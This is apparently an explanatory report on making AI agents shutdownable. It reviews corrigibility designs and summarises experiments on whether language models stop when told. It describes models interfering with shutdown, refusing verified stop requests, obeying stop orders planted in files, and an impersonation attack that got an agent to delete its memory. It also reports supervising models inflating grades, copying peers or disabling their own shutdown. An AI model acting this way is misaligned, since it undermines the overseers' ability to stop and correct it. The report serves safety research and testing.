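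A corrigible agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself. It may therefore create other agents only if they are corrigible too.

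Preserving the ability to shut a system down is the hardest requirement to meet when the system grows, because halting the invoice agent doesn't halt the nightly job it wrote. Soares and colleagues had no design that met all their requirements, even in the simple case of a shutdown button. Nayebi (2026), who restates those requirements, describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than the whole of human value, since its purpose is to let people correct a system that has gone wrong.

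### Ranking the stop command first

Strict priority ranks the stop command above the task instead of weighing one against the other. The agent first compares how well each plan obeys stop commands, and considers the task only if two plans tie. When the accountant rejects a bill, the agent stops instead of paying, whether the bill is for 10 euros or 10 million. The ranking can also cover whatever the agent builds, so that the agent always takes the time to make the nightly job check for a stop command.

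An uncertain agent rarely finds two plans that are equally likely to preserve shutdown. Suppose one plan pays every bill and leaves a 99.99% chance that shutdown will work, while another pays no bills and leaves a 99.991% chance. A strict ranking that puts shutdown first favours the useless second plan. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

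Designers could make the ranking less strict by using a huge penalty and capping the task's reward. If the agent loses a million points for disobeying a stop and can never earn more than 100 from the task, it will accept at most an extra 0.01% chance of disobeying to earn the full reward. But the cap has to hold as the agent gains abilities and access. If new accounts let it earn up to 10,000 points, it will accept up to an extra 1% chance.

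A ranking also protects only what its definition covers. Soares and colleagues expect an agent penalized for deception to look for ways of misleading people that fall outside the definition, and new tools would give it more ways to do so. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that has no incentive to resist.

All of this concerns an idealised agent with an explicit list of values. A language model has no such list for developers to reorder, so they would have to train the ranking into the model, test whether the model had learned it, and test again after any further training.

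### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, is meant to remove an agent's incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown. The agent has one score for its normal work and another for shutting down properly, which replaces the work score if somebody presses the shutdown button. The agent gains by preventing a press if the shutdown score is too low, and by causing one if it is too high.

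The technique adds a compensation that makes the two cases equal:

compensation = expected work score if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown score if somebody does

If the invoice agent expects 100 points from its work and 10 from a clean shutdown, the compensation is 90, and it expects 100 points either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up even a fraction of a point to change the chance that the button is pressed. They also prove that it shuts down properly after a press, because by then the compensation is fixed and the agent's remaining actions affect only its shutdown score.

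But the compensation also removes any reason for an agent to keep its sub-agents stoppable. Suppose the invoice agent loses 1 point of work by making the nightly job obey a stop, and loses 1,000 points in the shutdown score if the job ignores one. The compensation cancels the 1,000-point loss, so the agent has no reason to give up the 1 point.

| Nightly job | Work score | Shutdown score | Compensation | Total after a press |
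|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the stop | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Ignores the stop | 100 | −990 | 1,090 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop check to save one point. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because the compensation would rise with it. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site and won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stoppable. They add that it isn't clear what the machines should do in a shutdown, since halting them all at once could endanger people nearby.

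The design has another failure, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can also build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The agent acts as if it were certain that the button won't be pressed. With the arm in place, that would mean the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. An agent with more tools could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they fail.

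According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the failure with sub-agents but still makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, and so take bad bets. All these results are theorems about a three-step model in which the agent acts, sees whether somebody has pressed the button, and acts again. Using the design in a real system would require training the compensation into the agent and keeping it accurate. If retraining raised the value the agent placed on its work but left the compensation unchanged, the agent would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

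### No preference about when shutdown comes

Thornley's theorems assume that an agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or values them equally. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops that assumption. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. The agent prefers a long life in which more bills get paid to an equally long one in which fewer do, but it has no preference between any long life and any short one, however good or bad each is.

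Thornley defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. In his view, an agent with no preference about when it is shut down still wouldn't choose at random whether to resist. Both resisting and allowing shutdown leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one in the real world, so the agent is choosing between different odds. He argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Similarly, somebody who is happy with every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel won't bribe the owner to fix the spin.

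In his main example, an agent cares only about making paperclips. It can give up one paperclip to resist shutdown, which makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| Choice | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

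An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of life. For both lengths, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip, so it allows shutdown. The main attraction of the design is that the agent does this even though it has a goal nobody wanted. The design is meant as a backstop for when developers have failed to give the agent the right goals.

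The proof requires that resisting shutdown use up some of the agent's resources. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because an agent can't spend the same time and computing power on both resistance and its task. New tools may reduce the resources needed, but the theorem requires only a tiny amount. One exception is that the agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, so people need several ways to stop it. The agent may also "manage the news", for instance by building a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only if things turn out well. Thornley expects this to cause few problems in practice, partly because building the robot uses up resources.

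### Training the indifference into a model

To train such an agent, developers can reward it for varying the length of its life. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used small grids in which an agent collects coins until its moves run out. A button on the grid gives it extra moves. The agent plays the same grid 32 times and can't remember the earlier rounds. Its reward for a coin is:

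reward = λ^(a − (i − 1) ÷ k) × c ÷ m

Here, i is the round number, a is how many earlier rounds had the same length as this one, and k is the number of possible lengths. The coin's value is c, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a round of that length. Dividing by m means that a 2-point coin in a short round can earn the agent as much reward as a 4-point coin in a long one. The constant λ is below 1, so repeating a length lowers the reward.

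Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long life in rounds one and two. In round three, another long life multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short one multiplies it by about 1.11. An agent that chose the long life every time would get about a fifth of the normal reward by round 32. Alternating would be ideal, but the agent can't remember its last choice, so the best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

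*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reported an earlier experiment on simpler agents. Cullen and colleagues then tested whether this training carries over to new grids. They scored how randomly agents chose between two lengths, with 1 meaning an even split. On new grids, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, and agents with the new reward scored about 0.75. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored close to 1 on written versions of the puzzles. The researchers then gave it 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown. It did so on 47%, compared with 91% after ordinary training.

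That is a large drop, but a model that had learned to choose at random would also score about 47%. A model that followed the theory would never influence the overseer when doing so has a downside. In June 2026, Thornley, Cullen and colleagues published a newer experiment under the same title, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, that was better suited to distinguishing random choice from the behavior the theory requires. They trained two larger language models on 2,048 prompts whose outcomes were certain, then tested them on 500 prompts whose outcomes were uncertain. In the test prompts, delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length of life, as in the paperclip example.

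| Model | Average probability of delaying shutdown | Prompts on which delaying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 23% | 0% |

Both models ended up well below 50%, so they had not simply learned to choose at random. In control tests, Qwen tended to delay shutdown when that raised its score for each length, as the theory predicts. Llama still tended to avoid delaying shutdown in the same tests, which suggests that it had partly learned a cruder rule against doing so.

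This is evidence that the training affects choices it didn't directly target, but the models fall far short of the idealised agent. A system that always takes the most likely option would almost never delay shutdown, but language models often pick among options according to their probabilities. A model with a 30% chance of delaying shutdown at each choice would have about a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten choices. The models also picked from a list of labelled options, with no shell, no credentials and no long task to finish. The researchers name more realistic environments as their next step.

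Developers might unintentionally undo these preferences if they later train the agent on ordinary tasks. In the grid experiments, an ordinary reward produced agents that always chose the same length. Thornley argues that an agent has no need to change these preferences itself, because it can make plans and stick to them.

The design also leaves a gap around sub-agents. According to a reply posted with the June results, the preferences alone give no guarantee, because the agent will create sub-agents if that helps it in a life of any length. The reply adds that exact copies would have the same preferences, that making a capable agent without them would probably require a training process people could notice, and that the original agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing. This answer is reasonable for copies, but less so for the invoice agent's nightly job, which is an ordinary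 program and takes no training to write. An agent could also hire a model that another company has already trained without these preferences.

Most rival designs have less experimental support. Cullen and colleagues name only two others that have any: the interruptible learning methods of Orseau and Armstrong, and a 2025 proposal by R. J. Hudson. Hudson's method trains agents to act as if they could reject a shutdown request without penalty, but to accept the request when it comes.

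### Agents that seek shutdown

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed giving an agent the goal of being shut down, with useful work as a means to that end. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this into a safeguard against an agent's growing abilities. The agent's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal, if that fails, is to be helpful. It does useful work while it is too weak to reach the off switch, but if it becomes dangerously capable, it can reach the switch and turns itself off.

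Conitzer's design puts the agent inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments). The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple, fast shutdown button just outside it. Any dangerous ability should be enough to get the agent out of the inner sandbox. If unrestricted web access would be dangerous, the developers can create a public web page that triggers the shutdown after a single visit. If they fear manipulation, they can set puzzles about human thinking, chosen so that solving them is easier than manipulating a person.

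Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who do this will never create a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold. First, some level of ability below any dangerous level must be enough to open the inner sandbox. Second, the developers must test an agent at that level before they build a stronger one. Third, that agent must go straight to the button. Fourth, the developers must then stop building stronger agents. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and presents the proof mainly as a way to show what could go wrong.

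The most serious danger, which Soares and colleagues also warn of, is that the agent misbehaves to get itself switched off. Suppose the invoice agent can't reach its button but knows that the accountant will shut it down if it pays enough forged bills. If shutdown is worth 100 points, honest work is worth 10, and paying the forged bills has an even chance of causing a shutdown, misbehaving is worth at least 50. The inner sandbox is too strong in this case, because an agent too weak to open it can still cause harm. Conitzer also suggests promising to shut the agent down after it does a reasonable job, which would give it a harmless way to reach its goal if it believes the promise.

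Each new tool can give the agent a new way to do damage, so developers have to add a matching way out of the inner sandbox before the agent gets the tool. Another problem is that the agent might create other AI systems to make sure its shutdown succeeds. After a shutdown, a company may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the agent, and doing this repeatedly gradually removes the protection. Shutdown itself can also cause harm, because people may come to depend on an agent that works for years before it reaches the button. Conitzer reports no experiments, and notes that training might produce an agent that only appears to pursue shutdown while its developers are evaluating it.

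### What the designs cost

Thorstad argues that work on the shutdown problem has led to designs with a high "safety tax": they make agents safer by making them worse at their jobs. His example is the training by Cullen and colleagues. Suppose an agent can collect a 2-point coin in a short life, or press a button to live longer and collect a 4-point coin. An ordinary agent always takes the long life and gets 4 points. An agent trained to choose the length at random averages 3. If the 4-point coin were worth 100 instead, the averages would be 100 and 51. With ten possible lengths and only one valuable coin, the random agent could lose about 90% of the available points.

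Thorstad compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will be better off keeping the money whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had discussed a similar objection in 2025. The tax dodger would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, whereas Thornley's agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. But the people who use the agent do have a preference between the two, and they bear the loss.

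Cullen and colleagues define usefulness as the share of the available coins that an agent collects given the length it has chosen, so choosing a poor length doesn't lower its score. On new grids, agents with the new reward scored 11% or 18% higher on this measure than ordinary agents, depending on the learning method, but the definition makes this weaker evidence against Thorstad than it first seems. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by useful, and they plan to test that.

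Thornley has a better answer for agents in the real world, where they choose between plans with uncertain outcomes. Under some further assumptions, his agent adds up a plan's value over every possible length of its life and ignores how likely each length is, so it can still invest. If one plan earns a dollar immediately and another earns three dollars, but only later, the first totals 1 + 1 = 2 over a short and a long life and the second totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

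Ignoring those probabilities can still greatly reduce what an agent expects to earn. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can work legally for 1 dollar or steal 2. Either way, it will earn another 100 dollars if it is still running afterwards, but the chance of that is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals. Working earns 100 dollars on average and stealing earns 3. The agent steals anyway, because stealing brings in one dollar more whether or not it is shut down.

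Thornley accepts this as a drawback but argues that it is limited because the agent allows people to shut it down, and they can then retrain it to avoid theft and try again. That works for mistakes people can safely discover one at a time, but it doesn't recover a payment that the bank has already made final. Each round of retraining also has to leave the agent's indifference to shutdown intact.

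Thorstad's objection is strongest against this design, and he doesn't work through the others. Utility indifference hurts performance little while shutdown is unlikely, since the agent works exactly like an ordinary agent that expects nobody to press the button. Thornley points out that if shutdown is likely, the agent will still make long-term investments that are wasted when it is shut down. A shutdown-seeking agent may waste time looking for a way out of its sandbox. Conitzer thinks developers could ensure that the agent soon does better by giving up the search and working, but worries that a company might leave out the safety valve to save that time.

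## What tests show about whether current models stop when told

An office can test whether an agent stops when told, even though it can't look inside the agent to see which preferences its training produced. Researchers have run well over 150,000 such tests. Many current models stop almost every time under some conditions, but some of these models often fail to stop when the wording, the task or the apparent sender changes.

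### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In the largest experiment, reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 language models. The model solved simple maths problems on a computer and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would shut the computer down. The model could accept this and leave the work unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered. Some models did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

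How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Also telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

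Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt usually carries more weight than a user's message. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a company writes for its agent, so an office would naturally put a rule such as "always stop when an accountant tells you to" there.

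### A drive to survive or an unclear instruction

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. They rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem at once, so a run in which it first looked around and then allowed the shutdown counted as a failure.

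| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clearer instructions. If the models had a strong drive to survive, the warning about replacement should have made them resist again.

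Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. In a third of the runs where it didn't comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Gemini failed less often when instructed to allow shutdown, but 89% of those failures included this reasoning. In the discussion below the post, one of the two compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and a player might well treat the announcement as another puzzle.

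BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication from a one-week project. With the original wording, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in the much larger original experiment. With wording modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in another 100 runs. This is good evidence that the clearer wording helps, but a model that still resisted in 2% of runs would have a 13% chance of showing no resistance in 100 runs.

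Critics of the ambiguity explanation reply that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts that a model will resist shutdown to finish a task, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models were pursuing their assigned task. They argue that this differs from having a goal that carries over from one task to the next, because a clear instruction can override the pursuit of an assigned task. They describe the result as a risk of accidents and don't expect their wording of the instruction to work everywhere.

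For a stop guarantee, the cause matters less than whether the remedy lasts. Even if the office writes a clear rule today, a manager could recreate the conflict next month by telling the agent to finish every payment that night, whatever happens.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from the maths experiment that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The models were not about to cause serious harm, the experiment used a single task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed it in other models. The first two reasons are sound. The third depends on where the instruction to allow shutdown appeared, since o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of trials when that instruction was in the system prompt. His argument also concerns catastrophes, whereas an office needs shutdown to work in routine use.

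### 63,000 signed requests

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off partway through, inserts a stop request and records what the model does next. Almost any recorded job can become a test this way, so the method can show how a model behaves halfway through other work, which a single maths task can't.

The tests used 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs to fix in real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions of developers working with a coding agent. Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in every task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests included "Stop now, please", a cancellation of the task, news of an emergency elsewhere in the company, and a warning that the computing budget was almost used up.

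Biyani and colleagues signed each stop request with a secret key and put a fingerprint of the matching public key in the agent's instructions, so that the model could check whether the request was genuine. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or use a separate program to check the signature. Checking was optional, and after a successful check the model still had to choose one of the other three options. The table shows how often each model postponed, refused or tried to go on working.

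| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are low for most models, but a result from one kind of work doesn't carry over to another. Qwen failed 13 times as often on the command-line jobs as on the software repairs. The three collections also used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the type of work may not explain the whole difference.

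The kind of request also mattered. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18% of plain requests to stop but only 1% of those saying the task had been cancelled. A cancellation may work better because it leaves nothing to finish. Timing had opposite effects on different models. Qwen's failures on Terminal-Bench fell from 22% in the first tenth of a job to 3% in the last, while DeepSeek's on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. An office that tests its agent only at the start of a job could therefore miss most failures.

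The table leaves out replies in which the model neither stopped nor tried to work, such as empty or garbled ones. On Terminal-Bench, these made up 20% of DeepSeek's replies and 6% of Fable 5's. They are not resistance, but an agent that halts only when the model's reply tells it to would keep running. A well-designed harness can prevent this by halting whenever it gets no valid reply.

### Refusing a genuine order

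Some models checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine and carried on anyway. On SWE-chat, models made a successful check in 74% of tests, and those tests accounted for 61% of the failures. The failure rate works out at about 1.1% after a successful check and 2.0% without one. Since each model chose whether to check, the difference doesn't prove that checking made models more obedient.

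Another AI model sorted the reasons that models gave for not stopping. Those reasons may not be what actually caused the behaviour. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was suspicion that the request was fake, given in 39% of failures. Most of these cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the check in them. On SWE-chat, the most common reason was that the task came first. In half the SWE-bench failures, the model gave no reason and tried to keep working. Kimi sometimes treated the budget warning as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

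Some failures look like mistakes about the controls. In almost a fifth of the failures on SWE-chat, the model accepted the order in its explanation but chose the command for postponing. Biyani and colleagues count these as failures, and a safety engineer would agree, since an emergency stop has to work even when a person or machine misunderstands it.

The experiment blocked all task commands and recorded only the model's choice, so it didn't test whether a process would end and stay ended. A model can choose to stop and still keep running. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives an example from tests of AI agents that had their own files and accounts on Discord, a chat service. One agent, Ash, had no means of halting its own processing. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever somebody new wrote to it.

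### Obeying the wrong person

Anyone on a factory floor may press the emergency stop button, because a needless stop does little harm and someone could lose a hand if a machine keeps running. An AI agent routinely reads text from strangers, so if it obeyed stop commands from anyone, any supplier could switch it off by including one in an invoice.

Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding 32 stop requests per model in files and database results that the agent had to read for its work. Stopping was the wrong response to these requests. These runs had no signature check, and neither did another set in which the models received genuine requests as plain text. The table compares both sets with the signed requests on Terminal-Bench. It counts every reply that wasn't a stop as a failure, because the original scoring counts empty and garbled replies in the unsigned runs but not in the signed ones.

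| Model | Did not stop, signed request | Did not stop, unsigned request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

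Without signatures, the models that best obeyed genuine stop requests also tended to be the most likely to obey fake ones. Gemini missed only 4% of the genuine requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 planted fakes. Qwen obeyed none of the fakes but ignored nearly half the genuine requests. DeepSeek came closest to avoiding both errors. Training a model to be more obedient or more suspicious may therefore reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

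Signatures can avoid this trade-off, since a planted request can't carry a valid one unless somebody steals the key. Six of the seven models stopped more reliably with signatures. DeepSeek did much worse, largely because it gave replies that were neither a stop nor an attempt to work. The experiment tested planted requests only without the signature check, so it doesn't show how many models would use the check to reject a fake.

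A false order can make an AI agent delete files and give up administrative access as well as stop work. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash compared the permanent user IDs and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt. There, Ash accepted the name, began preparing to shut the system down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

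In this case, the impostor could have used the stop to take the agent away from its owner. Putting the owner's permanent user number in the agent's instructions would help on Discord, but an agent that also takes orders by email and telephone would need a reliable identity check for each. A signature is better because it doesn't depend on the channel. A program outside the model still has to check it, because a model can be persuaded that a check has succeeded.

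The same weakness could be useful against an attacker's agent. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether a website could halt a malicious agent by including text with an instruction to stop or an argument that the agent's task is illegitimate. The tests used four kinds of text and 550 harmful requests, with 250 harmless tasks for comparison. Halting was probabilistic and depended strongly on the model behind the agent, and every kind of text also halted some agents doing harmless tasks. The tests ensured that the agent always read the text. On a real website, an agent might never open the right page, so the measured halting rates are an upper limit. This kind of stop may give a website some protection, but it depends on how the attacker's own model responds to the text.

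### When one model has to stop another

Companies increasingly use one AI agent to supervise another. If the supervising agent decides when to halt the invoice agent, the supervisor's behaviour affects whether the stop works.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*, reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven models as supervisors of other models at a fictional company. Each supervisor had to grade another model's work or manage that model's files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions did not tell the supervisors to prevent this, but all seven sometimes did. Some inflated the grades, interfered with the shutdown or saved a copy of the other model. Gemini 3 Flash interfered in 99.7% of trials when the records showed a good working relationship with the other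 model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical.

The presence of another model also affected how some models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer present and 1% without one. Testing an agent alone could miss this behavior.

Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was, and that the risk fell to almost nothing without such language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. That rules out one explanation, but the team doesn't know what causes the behaviour.

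*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, covered five of the models. In most scenarios, it confirmed that models protect a trusted peer more than an untrusted one, but it did not confirm how often they do so. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original rates, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers then repeated their Gemini 3 Flash tests with the same set-up and also got different results. The provider may have changed the model without renaming it.

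The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the other model, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs. They may just be reluctant to harm a colleague, but that reluctance would still make a supervising model unreliable at triggering a stop. The office can avoid the problem by having ordinary software trigger the stop when payments exceed a fixed limit, and keeping the supervising model as an additional alarm.

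Its results also show that testing for only one kind of failure can mislead. Across three successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the combined rate of such behaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. Copying the other model's files fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, so a test for copying alone would have shown a large improvement, but behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 points.

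### What a run of successes proves

Fable 5 never failed to comply in 3,000 signed requests on Terminal-Bench, if empty and garbled replies don't count. That doesn't mean its true failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually ask for 95% confidence, which means excluding every value of p that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a simple rule:

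upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. To show a rate below one in 10,000, a tester would need 30,000 trials without a failure. AI is easier to test this way than machinery, because a computer can run 30,000 requests in a short time, while nobody can close a reactor valve that many times to see if it sticks.

The 3,000 requests are hard to treat as independent because they came from only 50 tasks, with 60 requests in each. If something about a task makes a model refuse, it will probably refuse several times in that task. If a task causes no trouble, the sixtieth request provides little information that the first didn't.

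The published results show how much this can matter. For DeepSeek on SWE-bench, Biyani and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.5% to 6.2%, which allows for the grouping by task. That is about three and a half times as wide as the interval for 3,000 independent trials would be. The precision is what about 240 independent trials would give. For Kimi on Terminal-Bench, the grouping hardly mattered. Applying both cases to a perfect score gives very different limits:

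| Similarity of results within a task | Equivalent number of independent trials | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| As for Kimi on Terminal-Bench | About 2,300 | 0.13% |
| As for DeepSeek on SWE-bench | About 240 | 1.2% |
| Complete | 50 | 6% |

Testers can't tell from a perfect score which row applies, because without failures they can't see whether failures cluster. In that case, Biyani and colleagues' method produces an interval from 0% to 0%, which they warn doesn't establish zero risk. A tester who wants a tight limit should use 3,000 different tasks with one request each.

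The calculation covers only the wordings that the testers chose. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 failed on 4% of unsigned requests that reported an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer and 70% of unsigned requests that warned about the budget. Testing only the first wording would have greatly underestimated the failure rate on the second. If the six wordings were a random sample of all the ways people ask an agent to stop, succeeding on all six would show only that fewer than 39% of wordings cause failures.

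An attacker looks for the wording, task and moment at which the stop fails, so an average over ordinary cases is little guide to how a model will behave under attack. The same was true of the failure rate of the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh. The tests also begin only when the request to stop arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making that request would get a perfect score.

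Finally, the limit applies only to the model version and conditions tested, whereas a valve's failure rate also applies to similar valves. The change in Gemini 3 Flash's results shows that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, so the office has to test again after an update.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real work. The usual concern is that it will behave better, but in the maths experiment recognition may have made Gemini behave worse, since it sometimes treated the shutdown notice as a puzzle to solve.

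Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each recording was to be a test. With the stop request included, SWE-bench recordings scored 0.95 and Terminal-Bench recordings 0.98. The recorded developer sessions scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with it. That second score is close to the 0.81 average that the same models gave genuine recordings of AI at work from a separate collection.

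This is a good argument for building stop tests from an organisation's own records. The office could replay last month's invoice sessions and insert a stop request at a random point in each. But the scores reflect only the judges' opinions, and the model under test may notice different clues. It may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its written reasoning isn't enough to rule this out. Lee and colleagues cite audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that found such unspoken awareness in shutdown scenarios.

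### Whether newer models comply more

The results for Grok 4 and Grok 4.6 are hard to compare because the experiments measured different things. In the earlier maths experiment, Grok 4 could interfere with a shutdown mechanism, and it resisted in 72% of trials after a clear request to allow shutdown. The later experiment asked Grok 4.6 only to choose a reply, and it almost never failed to comply with a signed request. Running the maths experiment on the newer models would be a fairer comparison.

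Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models the same plain, unsigned request to stop, once in each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Within some families, the later models complied more. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 failed to stop in 8% of tasks, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 never failed, though 8% is only four tasks, so chance could easily account for the difference. Kimi's failure rate fell from 16% for K2.6 to 4% for K3. However, Sonnet 5, also from Anthropic, failed in 44% of tasks.

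This was also an easy test, with 15 of the 19 models at or below 10%. Fable 5 scored a perfect 0% on it but failed to stop in 23% of the unsigned tests on Terminal-Bench. Model size isn't a reliable predictor either. In the replication of the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, larger Qwen models generally protected their peers less than smaller ones, but not at every step up in size. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more and GPT-5.2 protect them less, so changing the reasoning setting can alter how well the same model stops another.

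## Re-checking an AI system's stop as it gains tools and abilities

A new model version can change how an agent responds to a request to stop, and a new tool can let it do things that the existing stop doesn't cover. Repeating every test after every change would leave an office little time for its other work. The office can avoid most of this retesting by building the stop so that some of the evidence that it works holds whatever the model does, and by recording what the rest of the evidence depends on.

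### A guard that works with any controller

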